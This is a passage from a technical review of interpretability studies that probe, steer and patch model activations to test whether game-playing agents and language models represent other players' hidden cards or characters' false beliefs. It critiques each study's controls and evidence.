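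Belinkov also describes early studies that edited a model's activations and got conflicting results. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech, and found that this didn't always hurt performance much, even when a probe had detected the property accurately. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for whether a verb should be singular or plural to adjust the activations. This improved the model's performance on sentences designed to test agreement, which suggests that the model used the information the probe had found. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether the model uses the property.

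More recent work also distinguishes what a probe can decode from what the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes steering as a causal test for probes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into smaller components and found that the components closest to the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's answers. The study is small and covers only one kind of probe, but it gives a reason not to assume that a probe's weights show what the model uses.

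### An opponent's hand in Indian rummy

The agent in *IRumAI* is a network with about 580,000 parameters, not a language model. It takes a description of the game as 527 numbers and chooses which card to draw or discard. Each player holds thirteen cards and tries to arrange them into runs and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the top card of the face-up pile, which the opponent sees, or an unknown card from the deck, and then discards one face up.

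Vignesh Mohan, who built the agent, trained one linear layer to predict which of the 52 cards the opponent held. Its input was a vector of 256 numbers from the last shared layer, just before the network chooses its move. The data came from 6,000 games against three scripted opponents, with a fifth of the games held out. The probe reached an AUC of 0.744, against 0.710 for the card-counting baseline and 0.500 for random guessing. Ruling out cards visible elsewhere is therefore enough to achieve most of the probe's advantage over chance. The probe's gain over the baseline is clearer in the thirteen highest-ranked cards, at 47.2% against 37.3%.

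The probe has the right target, the opponent's actual cards, but the agent's input already contains part of the answer. One block of the input marks every card the opponent has taken from the face-up pile, and another marks the opponent's discards. A card in the first block but not the second is almost certainly still in the opponent's hand. The card-counting baseline gives such a card no more weight than one nobody has seen.

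A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The baseline's 37.3% corresponds to about 35 possible cards, because 13/35 is 37.1%. Suppose the opponent has openly taken three of these cards and kept them. A rule that lists those three first and picks the other ten at random from the remaining 32 would find, on average,

$$3 + 10 \times \frac{10}{32} \approx 6.1$$

of the thirteen cards, or 47%. This is the probe's score, and the rule needs no inference about the opponent's plans. How much of the gap it explains depends on how many such cards the scripted opponents usually held. Training the same linear layer on the 527 input numbers would settle most of the question, but the study reports no such baseline. It also reports no untrained copy, control task or edit.

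Mohan suggests that the network has learned to extract information from the opponent's draws and discards. The results are consistent with this, but they are also consistent with a network that passes its record of the opponent's draws through to the last layer.

A probe may not find even this much in a card-playing agent. *SkyNet* (2026) reports that linear probes on an ordinary agent in another card game predicted the total of the opponent's hidden cards no better than guessing the average. After training meant to make the agent keep track of hidden information, a probe on the best set of activations explained about 17% of the variation in that total. Probes may do better on the rummy network because it has learned more about its opponent, or only because its input records more of what the opponent holds.

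### Hand strength in a model trained on poker

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel and colleagues trained a GPT-2-based model with 87 million parameters on more than two million simulated hands of Texas Hold'em. Each of the six players has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. The training text records the whole hand, including every player's private cards.

Their first probes predict hand rank (categories such as a pair or two pairs). A linear probe reached about 80% accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer reached about 98%. Hand rank depends only on a player's own cards and the shared ones, all of which are in the text. Recognising a pair requires comparing cards, which a hidden layer can do, so the 18-point gap may reflect comparisons made by the second probe, not the model. The linear result is better evidence about the model, but the study doesn't compare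 it with a linear classifier trained on the cards in the text.

For the second test, Kamel and colleagues hid every private card except player one's, which were again in the input. They trained a probe with a hidden layer to predict the hand's equity. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulated games, which corresponds to about 35% of the variation. They did not train a probe to recover the opponents' hidden cards.

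The equity probe worked best in the earliest layers and grew weaker after about the fifth. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers discard details that don't help predict the next token. A simpler explanation is that early activations closely reflect the cards in the text, and the probe computes the strength of the hand from that information. Training the same probe directly on the cards, or on activations from an untrained copy of the model, would help distinguish the two explanations.

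Their own theory also predicts something that these results don't test. Write b(s) for the probability that the model should give to each possible full state s of the game, including everyone's cards. The probability of a future event F is then

$$P(F \mid \text{history}) = \sum_s b(s)\, v_F(s),$$

where v_F(s) is the chance of F if the state is s. This is a weighted sum, and so is equity, as an average over the same states. If the activations stored b(s) in linear form, a linear probe would be enough to recover equity. The reported result comes from a nonlinear one.

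The appendix describes a programme of probes for the hands players might hold, along with "causal edits along probe directions". According to the appendix, these edits should change the model's actions in predictable ways. The study reports no results from either, and its conclusion leaves extracting the model's beliefs about hidden parts of the game to future work.

### The two studies and the four claims

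Neither study tests any claim beyond decodability, and only the rummy study tests it for another party's cards.

| Claim | *IRumAI* | *Emergent World Beliefs* |
|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable | Yes, compared with card counting; open, compared with the agent's own input | Shown for a player's own hand strength; no probe for an opponent's cards |
| The model uses it | Open, because there is no edit | Open, because the proposed edits have no reported results |
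| The model uses it as the other party's | Open, because these opponents always know their own cards | Open, because neither probe targets what another player knows |
| The model's report agrees with what it uses | Doesn't apply, because the agent only makes moves | Open, because nobody asked the model what another player held |

The rummy agent would be convenient for testing the second claim because its probe has a separate direction for each card, in the layer that feeds the choice of move. An experimenter could push the activation towards "the opponent holds the seven of hearts" and check whether the agent becomes less likely to discard the six or eight of hearts. The effect would have to exceed the random baseline and appear on the cards that would help an opponent holding the seven.

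## Steering the model along the direction a probe finds

Steering changes a model's activation h to h' = h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets how far to push along it. For example, it could push the rummy agent's activation towards "the opponent holds the seven of hearts". The hard parts are choosing v and α, and deciding in advance what the model should then do differently.

### Choosing the direction and the strength

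When v is a probe's weight vector w, the push always changes the probe's own reading, because

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha w) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

If a probe outputs "red" after the model's activations have been edited along the probe's direction, that confirms only that the edit was calculated correctly. Evidence about the model has to come from what the model writes or does after the edit.

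The other common choice is a difference of class means,

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{blue}} - \bar{h}_{\text{red}},$$

which is the average activation over stories in which Anna believes the cup is blue, minus the average over stories in which she believes it is red. This needs labelled stories but no probe. It also gives α a natural scale, because at α = 1 the average "red" activation lands exactly on the average "blue" one.

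A probe's weights can be a good direction for decoding but a poor one for steering, and they can differ from the difference of means. Suppose one number in the activation is higher by 1 on average when Anna believes the cup is blue. A second number is unrelated to her belief, but the noise in the two numbers has equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear probe subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first, which cancels much of the noise. Steering along the probe's weights therefore raises the first number and lowers the second, which may affect something unrelated to Anna, while steering along the difference of means raises only the first.

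A weak push may do nothing, and a very strong one can make the model write nonsense, so researchers try several strengths. They should compare these on separate data, as they should when choosing a probe's layer. Sobotka and colleagues, for example, tried strengths of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 and chose among them on 50 held-out trials. They steered at the layer that their search for the best probe had selected. This is convenient, but the layer where information is easiest to read may come after the model has used it, or long before.

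In the cup story, a push towards red succeeds if it changes the answer about Anna to "red" more often than the random baseline does, and does not change answers about other people's beliefs or about the cup itself.

### Othello-GPT as the model for later work

Decoding a variable and then editing it became standard after 2023, when Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Their probes recovered the state of each square from the model's activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to moves legal on that board, even if no real game could have reached it.

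Those first probes were nonlinear. Linear probes had done much worse when the labels separated black pieces from white, but Neel Nanda and colleagues found that they worked well when the labels separated the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A failed linear probe can therefore reflect a poor choice of labels. Adding the new probes' directions to the model's activations was enough to change its representation of the board.

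Othello suits this method unusually well because its rules determine exactly which moves should become legal after an edit. But both players see the whole board, so the model never had to represent something that one player knew and the other didn't.

### Steering answers about a mistaken character

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) applied the routine to two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, using stories about false beliefs from BigToM. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and labelled the statement twice, once for whether the character believes it and once for whether an omniscient reader would.

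They trained a separate linear probe on each attention head, one of the units within a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens. On Mistral-7B, probes on many heads predicted the omniscient reader's belief accurately. Most probes did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. The model has about a thousand heads, so a few high scores could be luck, although luck wouldn't concentrate them in the middle layers.

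Other probes sorted the statements into all four combinations of the two labels. One combination, false statements that Noor believes, gives a direction for "she is mistaken about this".

Zhu and colleagues steered the model by shifting the outputs of the attention heads with the most accurate probes while the model answered two-option questions. They measured the shift in standard deviations of each head's activations along the chosen direction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about what the character believes. "Both" is the percentage of scenarios in which the model answered correctly both when the character saw the change and when the character did not.

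| Model and direction of the push | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no edit | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, towards "the character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, away from "this is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, towards "the character believes this, and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, no edit | 73 | 47 | 37 |
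| DeepSeek, random | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek, towards "the character believes this, and it is false" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Random pushes barely changed the scores, so disturbing the heads in general didn't cause the large effects. But the direction for the character's belief by itself also had no effect on Mistral. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong signal for the facts may have overpowered it. Both directions that worked on Mistral involve moving away from the facts, so the edit may simply have made the model less likely to answer with the real state of the world, whatever the character believed.

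By a rough calculation, this reluctance could account for about 24 of the 33 points that Mistral gained on false beliefs, and about 11 of DeepSeek's 27. The calculation assumes that a model answers "almond" when its evidence that Noor saw the swap exceeds a threshold, and that this evidence is normally distributed with the same spread in both versions. Before the edit, Mistral gave the factual answer in 95% of true-belief stories and, if every wrong answer was the other option, in 67% of false-belief ones. Raising the threshold until the first figure fell to 85% would lower the second to 43%, which would raise accuracy on false beliefs from 33% to 57%. These estimates may be too high, because Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the loss on true beliefs to answers in an invalid format.

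They also tested the directions found on these questions on two other tasks. In the first, the model predicts what the character will do next, and steering helped. Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40% for false beliefs and fell only from 92% to 90% for true ones. In the second, the model sees the character's action and infers what she believes. Here Mistral gained 16 points on false beliefs and lost 18 on true ones, while DeepSeek gained 7 and lost 7. Such similar gains and losses would be expected if the edit only made the models less likely to answer with the facts.

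This kind of edit would also be limited evidence even if every score had risen. The researchers add the same vectors to a story about milk and a story about a flood, so the vectors can't carry content specific to one story, such as "oat milk". At most they carry something like "the character is mistaken". Adding them should then make the model wrong about Noor when she did see the swap, because she isn't mistaken in that version. Accuracy on true-belief stories should therefore fall if the edit works as intended, but it would also fall if the edit damaged the model, so the benchmark score can't distinguish the two.

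Asking more questions about the same story would give better evidence. Noor's coworker made the swap and knows that the pitcher contains almond milk. An edit to the model's representation of Noor's belief should change answers about her from "almond" to "oat" while leaving answers about the coworker and the pitcher at "almond". The three benchmark tasks ask only about the protagonist. The check matters because Steele and colleagues found a token at which one edit changed answers about both the character and reality.

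Zhu and colleagues also traced which words of the story most affected the activations' position along the steering direction. The most influential words described the character's desire and first action, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character saw it. This gives some further support to their interpretation, because a direction that tracks mistaken belief should depend on these words. However, a probe could pick up the same pattern from information that the model doesn't use.

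*Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, takes the probe results to mean that the models can appreciate that a character's belief differs from their own, which seems too strong. The probes show that both labels can be decoded, and the edits show that some related directions affect answers, but neither result shows that the model uses one of those directions to represent Noor's belief.

### Steering without a probe

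In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) repeated the probing on twelve Pythia and Llama-2 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They probed the whole activation at each layer instead of separate heads. Accuracy on the omniscient reader's belief approached 100%, and even the smallest model reached 95%. Accuracy on the character's belief varied much more between models, at around 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning raised it by up to 29 points in the smaller models.

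The probe may reach 95% on such a small model through the last-mention shortcut, by detecting only whether the statement repeats the most recent description of the pitcher.

 

Bortoletto and colleagues ran two controls. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, and probes restricted to a few of the directions in which the activations varied most kept much of their accuracy. They conclude that the probes capture structured representations of belief and not spurious correlations. The controls show that the probes weren't just memorising labels, but shuffling the labels can't rule out that the probes relied on a shortcut in the wording.

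Small changes to the prompt affected how accurately the probes decoded the character's belief. Stating Noor's initial belief outright made her final belief easier to decode. Accuracy generally fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement, added an irrelevant statement from another story, or specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, though they had expected this last change to help. Probes for the omniscient reader's belief stayed at about 95% accuracy or higher under all of these changes. A direction found for the character's belief with one prompt may therefore not be the right one to edit under another.

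Bortoletto and colleagues steered the model using a difference of means. They paired each story with a positive and a negative completion, such as a true and a false statement of belief, and averaged the differences between the resulting activations to get a vector for each layer. They added these vectors at every token the model generated. Llama-2-70B requires 80 vectors, one per layer, whereas the earlier method requires a probe for each of the model's 5,120 attention heads. The table shows percent accuracy on questions about the character's belief, before and after steering.

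| Model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 → 66 | 44 → 71 | 44 → 54 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84 → 97 | 56 → 94 | 47 → 91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 90 → 99 | 87 → 97 | 78 → 95 |

The method of Zhu and colleagues did much less on the same models. On Llama-2-13B-chat, for instance, it raised "both" from 47% to 59%.

A reluctance to answer with the facts can't explain the new gains, because accuracy rose on both true and false beliefs. The vector was the same for every story, so it couldn't have indicated which answer was right. Llama-2-13B-chat must already have been able to infer most of the answers from the text, and the edit helped it produce them.

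It is less clear what the edit corrected. Without it, Llama-2-7B scored 44% on true beliefs, 44% on false beliefs and 44% on both together, so it apparently got each scenario either right in both versions or wrong in both. A model that tracked beliefs badly would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but one that always chose the same option would produce it if the correct answer came in the same place in both versions. Weakening that bias would raise both accuracies without changing how the model represents Noor.

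A further control fits this explanation. Bortoletto and colleagues replaced the swap with an event that doesn't affect the milk, such as a musician starting to play. Noor's belief then matches the facts whether or not she notices the event, yet the edit improved every model's scores here too. The researchers take this as a sign that steering doesn't harm other abilities. The improvement also suggests that the vector helps models answer these questions in general, not only take Noor's perspective. The researchers compared their method only with the earlier one and with no edit, so this comparison also lacks a random vector of equal size.

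### Steering estimates of an opponent

Games let researchers check whether an edit changes what a model does, not just how it answers questions about beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game.

In the matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from earlier rounds. The poker game is the version with three players and twenty cards. In The Chameleon, four players see a category and sixteen possible words, and three of them are told the secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, then they vote on who doesn't know the word. In one example, a player who has heard the clues "Factory" and "Steam" might guess that the secret is "industrial revolution".

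The probes predicted the opponent's strategy and the equilibrium in the matrix game, the opponent's card in poker, and the secret word and the chameleon's identity in the last game. They were more accurate than the models' stated guesses on all but the secret word. Only the card, the secret word and the chameleon's identity are things that another player knows and the model may not. The opponent's strategy is a habit, and the equilibrium follows from the payoffs in the prompt.

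The secret word was also the only target without a trained probe. Sobotka and colleagues instead measured how closely an activation aligned with the model's own vectors for the candidate words, and steered with the same vectors.

To judge the steering, they needed to know what the model would do if the edited belief were true. They therefore compared the steered model with the same model in a counterfactual game, which they call the contrast. If they steer towards "the opponent holds a higher card", then in the contrast the opponent really holds such a card and bets accordingly. They measured how far apart the two sets of action probabilities p and q were with the total variation distance,

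$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \lvert p(a) - q(a) \rvert.$$

With two actions, this distance is the difference between the probabilities of choosing A. Suppose the model chooses A with probability 0.80 without the edit, 0.75 with it and 0.30 in the contrast. The edit reduces the distance to the contrast from 0.50 to 0.45, so the trial counts as a move towards the target, even though the model's play has hardly changed.

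In the matrix games, steering moved play closer to the contrast in around 70% of 300 trials. In poker, gpt-oss stayed near the 50% expected by chance, and in The Chameleon steering had no effect beyond chance. Sobotka and colleagues attribute the Chameleon result to the use of untrained directions for the secret word, so it is weak evidence about whether the models use what they infer about the word.

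The 70% result differs from 50% by far more than the sampling error, which is about three percentage points for 300 trials. This supports the claim that the direction for the opponent's strategy affects play, although steering by the same amount in a random direction would give a safer baseline than an assumed 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the margin of error with 200 trials is about seven points either way, so a small effect remains possible.

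The contrast is also hard to reproduce by steering, because it involves more than a change in belief. An opponent with a higher card may bet more, which makes it more expensive to call. A model might respond to the size of the bet as well as to the likely card, and editing its estimate of the card would reproduce only its response to the card.

Steering also shouldn't be expected to succeed in 100% of the matrix games, because Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs independently and at random, so in half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In their example prompt, B earns 9.6 points to A's 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 to A's 4.4 if the opponent plays B. A sensible player chooses B either way, so steering its estimate of the opponent's strategy should not change its choice. If steering succeeded in 90% of the games where the estimate matters and in 50% of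 the others, the overall rate would be 70%. Real models are unlikely to show such a clean split, but the pooled figure can't rule it out.

### How much the models lose by ignoring what a probe can read

Sobotka and colleagues also calculated what the models could have earned by playing the best response to the decoded belief. That response beat the model's own play in about 95% of matrix games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have captured 96.2% of the possible improvement, whereas the model's own play covered only 34.4% of the gap between choosing at random and playing optimally.

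The 95% mostly measures how often the decoded belief picks out the better action. The researchers scored each model on its probabilities for the two actions. Any mixture of a better and a worse action scores lower than always choosing the better one, so a model that chose the better action with 99% probability would still count as beaten. The 34.4% is stronger evidence of poor play, and the researchers report that their conclusion also held when they scored only each model's most probable action.

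But a model can play badly for reasons other than neglecting its belief about the opponent. Half of the games have a dominant action, which a player can find without any such belief, so a model that chooses badly in those games has failed to compare payoffs. Restricting the analysis to the other half would measure more fairly how much each model loses by neglecting its belief.

The model's preference for the letter A explains part of the loss. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When B was the best response, the model gave it a much lower probability, which varied widely. The model still preferred A when the researchers swapped the labels. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the model's play considerably, but it didn't consistently raise payoffs.

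Newer models may make better use of their beliefs. Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models, so Sobotka and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 mini's play with its stated beliefs. The best response to those beliefs would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before choosing, mostly lost the preference for a particular letter.

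### Poor use of a belief, or the wrong direction

Weak steering has at least two possible explanations. The models may encode an accurate belief but convert it poorly into actions. Or their choices may depend on a richer representation, and the probe's direction is only one part of it.

Sobotka and colleagues treat the second possibility as one way the first could come about. They argue that later parts of the model could easily read anything that a linear probe can, and would then only need to compare the expected payoffs of two actions. If a model has such an accurate estimate available and still plays badly, it has failed to use that estimate, whatever else it relies on.

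This is a reasonable definition of a gap between belief and action, but it leaves open whether the model uses a belief about the opponent. A model that ignores the probe's direction and relies on another estimate of the opponent does use such a belief, and someone trying to monitor or correct it through the probe's direction would miss it. The definition counts this as the same gap as using no belief about the opponent, so the weak steering results can't distinguish the two cases.

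Some of their other results favour the wrong-direction explanation, or at least the view that the models act on something other than the decoded variable. In one experiment, the opponent was one of two types, and the prompts described the types in three different ways. The opponent's type was hardest to decode when the types differed only in their payoffs, yet in that condition Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen 86%. The researchers suggest that the models may have worked directly from the history and the payoffs, without representing the type in between. This remains a hypothesis, because the prompts also differed in how much information about strategies they included.

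The choice of layer could also have weakened the edits. In Llama, the best probe for the opponent's strategy read layer 10 of 80. The opponent's real moves were still in the prompt, and the 70 later layers could still use them. In Qwen, the best probe for the opponent's card read layer 60 of 64, which left only four layers for a changed estimate to affect the bet.

Other evidence suggests that the models are poor at converting beliefs about the opponent into actions. Probes could still decode the opponent's strategy and type in the late layers, where the model forms its choice. In Llama, probe accuracy for the opponent's type jumped at around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. This order fits a model that first infers the type and then acts on it, though the evidence is only correlational. If a badly chosen steering direction were the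 only problem, writing an accurate belief into the prompt should have improved the models' payoffs more reliably than it did.

The contrast games could help decide between the explanations. If play differs greatly between the original game and the contrast, the model responds to evidence about its opponent, and a weak response to steering would suggest that the edit missed what carries that evidence. If play barely differs, poor conversion becomes more likely. The share of trials that moved closer doesn't measure the size of this difference. A more direct test would replace the whole activation with the one from the contrast, at the same layer and token. If this swap changed play a lot where steering along the probe's direction had changed it little, that would suggest the probe found the wrong direction.

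## Swapping activations between matched stories

Unlike steering, a swap doesn't require the experimenter to choose a direction or a strength, because the replacement activation comes from the model's run on another text. The conclusions a swap can support depend on how the two texts differ.

### One swap, step by step

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues present the restaurant stories about Carla's cup in their conference slides, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*. In the recipient story, which receives the swapped activation, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee. In the donor story, which supplies the activation, Carla pours tea and then Bob pours water. Both texts ask about Carla's belief and end with "Answer:".

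1. Run the model on the donor story and save the activation at the final colon at one layer.
2. Run the model on the recipient story and, at the same layer, replace the activation at the final colon with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and record the answer.

Without the swap, the model answers "coffee". The swap does not change the recipient's earlier tokens, so the remaining layers can still use information from them. Repeating the swap at each layer shows what the activation at the colon contributes there.

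### Comparing the model with an algorithm

A changed answer alone doesn't show what information the swapped activation carried. To find out, researchers use causal abstraction. They write down an algorithm that would give the same answers as the model, then check whether changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as swapping the matching activations.

For the restaurant stories, Prakash and colleagues propose an algorithm with four steps:

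1. Label each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. Attach to each drink the labels of the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question names a character and a container, find the drink with their labels attached and take that drink's own label.
4. Find the drink with this label and output its name.

In the recipient story, step 3 returns "second" and step 4 returns "coffee". In the donor story, they return "first" and "tea". If we run the algorithm on the recipient story but overwrite the result of step 3 with the donor's value, "first", step 4 returns the first drink in the recipient story, which is beer. If the model's activation at the final colon holds the result of step 3 at some layer, replacing it with the donor's activation at that layer should make the model answer "beer".

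Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the edited model and the edited algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,M_{h \leftarrow h(d_i)}(r_i) = A_{V \leftarrow V(d_i)}(r_i)\,\right].$$

Here r_i and d_i are the recipient and donor stories of pair i, M is the language model and A is the algorithm. The subscripts set the activation h and the variable V to their values on the donor story. The bracket is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. The pairs should be ones where the edit changes the algorithm's output, since otherwise a swap that does nothing would get a perfect score.

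### Learning which subspace to swap

To swap only the subspace that holds one variable, researchers use

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_r + RR^{\top}(h_d - h_r),$$

where h_r and h_d are the recipient's and donor's activations, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length one. The product RRᵀ keeps the part of the difference that lies in those directions and discards the rest. With a single direction, the new activation has the donor's value along it and the recipient's values along every direction perpendicular to it.

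Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns R from examples. It performs the swap on many training pairs, measures the probability the model gives to the answer that the algorithm predicts, and adjusts R by gradient descent to raise that probability. The language model stays unchanged. The method is called "distributed" because a variable may be spread across many of the numbers in an activation. DAS differs from a probe in that it learns directions that control the model's answer, rather than directions from which a label can be read.

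The search is very flexible. In a model with 3,584 numbers per activation, such as Qwen2.5-7B, R contains 28,672 numbers for an eight-dimensional subspace. Researchers therefore test the subspace on new pairs and compare it with random subspaces. Critics still object that a flexible enough search can match an algorithm to almost any network.

Prakash and colleagues use a more restricted method, Desiderata-based Component Masking. It computes the main directions in which activations from 500 samples vary and learns which of them to swap. A penalty on the number of directions selected keeps the subspace small.

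### The swap that produces "beer"

Prakash and colleagues swapped the activation at the final colon at each of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's 80 layers, using 80 pairs of stories like the one about Carla's cup. Between layers 34 and 52, the swap consistently changed the answer to "beer". After layer 56, it changed the answer to the donor's drink, "tea", in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to hold a label for the right drink first, then retrieve the drink's name between layers 52 and 56. Swapping only the learned subspaces had the same effects.

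The change to "beer" is stronger evidence than the change to "tea" because it has fewer possible explanations. "Tea" is the donor's answer, so swapping in any activation that already contained that answer would produce it, however the model had worked it out. "Beer" isn't the right answer to either story and doesn't appear in the donor story, so the model must have combined something from the donor run with the text of the recipient story. The algorithm predicts that it would combine the donor's position with the recipient's drink.

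The swap might instead disrupt the model, causing it to avoid "coffee" and name the only other drink in the story. But disruption wouldn't explain why the same swap produces "tea" when made a few layers later. In stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, a disrupted model would also have two wrong drinks to choose from. Prakash and colleagues ran such stories on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and report the same mechanism. Another useful control would be a donor story in which Carla also comes second. If the model uses the algorithm, the answer should stay "coffee" after a swap between layers 34 and 52, whereas a disruptive swap would still change it.

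### How the model links a drink to a character

Steps 3 and 4 of the algorithm use the same attention-based operation, which Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. An attention head computes a query vector q from the current token and a key vector k from each earlier token. It weights each earlier token in proportion to exp(q · k/√d), where d is the dimension of these vectors. The head then copies information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights.

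In a lookback, the model copies one label to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the address, sits next to information that may be useful later, called the payload. The copy at the later token is called the pointer. The pointer's query matches the address's key, so attention brings the payload forward to the later token. This arrangement makes sense because the model processes the story before it reaches the question that determines which drink is relevant.

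The binding lookback carries out step 3. At each drink's token, the labels of the character and container form the address, and the drink's own label is the payload. The answer lookback carries out step 4, with that label as the pointer and the drink's name as the payload.

To test the binding lookback, the researchers used donor stories with the same characters, containers and drinks but with the two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with the donor's activations at the same words. Because the words match, transferring only a word's identity would change nothing. But the new activation at "beer" carries the labels for the second character and container, which the question about Carla's cup refers to. The model's answer changed to "beer", most reliably at layers 33 to 38.

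A further experiment looked for the original labels at the character and container tokens. Swapping these labels should change the address and the pointer together, so they still match and the answer stays the same. The answer should change only if the experimenters keep the activations at the drink tokens fixed. Both predictions held, and the change appeared between layers 20 and 34. Correctly predicting when a swap will have no effect is good support for the algorithm, because a swap that simply disrupted the model would probably have changed the answer in both cases.

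| Lookback | Activations swapped | New answer | Layers in Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding: original labels | Characters and containers, with the drinks kept fixed | The other drink | 20–34 |
| Binding: address and payload | Both drinks | The other drink | 33–38 |
| Answer: pointer | Final colon | Drink in the donor's position | 34–52 |
| Answer: payload | Final colon | The donor's drink | After 56 |
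| Visibility: original label | Sentences about who can see whom | The drink instead of "unknown" | 10–23 |
| Visibility: payload | Question and answer | The drink instead of "unknown" | After 31 |

These binding and answer lookbacks are strong evidence that the model uses the labels. They are weaker evidence that it represents Carla's belief, because the same steps would answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which isn't about belief. Earlier work found similar labels in models that keep track of which object belongs to whom. However, the record depends on the character, because the address includes her label. When the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, no drink has a matching pair of labels, which fits the correct answer, "unknown".

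### Who can see whom

When one character can see another, the model has to do more than find the drink a character handled. The slides give a second pair of stories for this case. In the recipient story, Karen fills a flute with soda, Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can observe the other, so the right answer to what Karen believes the jar contains is "unknown". The donor is the story about Carla's tea and Bob's water, with added sentences stating that Carla can observe Bob but Bob can't observe Carla. Its question is about Carla's own cup, so its answer is "tea". If a swap transfers only the fact that the character being asked about can see the other, the answer about Karen should become "coffee", which is again the answer to neither story.

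Swapping the activations in the sentences about visibility had this effect between layers 10 and 23, and swapping those in the question and answer had it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31 neither swap worked alone, but swapping both together worked from layer 10 onwards. Prakash and colleagues infer a third lookback, the visibility lookback. On this account, the model creates a label for the relation between the two characters, and swapping only one set of tokens in the middle layers leaves the address and the pointer mismatched.

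The double swap shows that the information is somewhere among these tokens at every stage. It is weaker evidence for a lookback, because it replaces almost everything the model could have derived from the visibility sentences. It would also succeed if the information moved to the question gradually over layers 24 to 31.

It is also unclear what the visibility lookback retrieves. Blocking attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences made the swaps less effective, so the researchers suspect that the payload is the label of the character being watched. They can't determine this from stories with only two characters.

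This lookback is the best evidence of the three that the model uses information as a character's own knowledge. The swap makes the model treat Karen as knowing something she didn't know before, while the drinks in the story stay the same. A full test would also check the model's answers about what Max believes and what the jar really contains, since neither should change.

### Other models and stories

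Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, swapping only whole activations, and found the same pattern. None of the three models consistently solved three-character stories with visibility sentences, so the three-character results cover only the binding and answer lookbacks.

They also found preliminary evidence in BigToM, the more natural stories used in the steering experiments, which include questions about false beliefs. In one pair, the answer to the recipient story is "almond milk", and the answer to the donor story, which is on a different subject, is "thrilling plot". Swapping the last token's activations in Llama-3-70B at layers 33 to 51 produced "oat milk", the other option in the recipient story. Swapping them after layer 59 produced "thrilling plot". These layers are close to those in the restaurant stories.

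However, the subspaces that held the labels differed considerably between the two datasets. The model may use the same algorithm on both but store its variables in different directions, so a probe or edit built from restaurant stories could fail on BigToM.

### The colour token doesn't separate belief from reality

The restaurant stories contain no false beliefs, so testing how a model keeps beliefs apart from the facts requires a story like the one about Anna's cup.

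Steele and colleagues used DAS at the token that names a colour. They trained one subspace to control answers about Anna and another to control answers about the cup, then tested each on the other question. They measured transfer, which is a subspace's effect on the other question as a fraction of its effect on its own, with random subspaces as the baseline. A transfer of 1 means that the subspace controls both answers equally well, and 0 means that it affects the other answer no more than a random subspace does. Transfer averaged between 0.87 and 0.95 in the three main models, so the subspace, which the researchers call a value slot, seems to hold a colour without marking it as believed or real.

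The result held at five layers, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through a 7B model. It also held when the stories were about materials instead of colours, with a transfer of 0.94 on Qwen2.5-14B.

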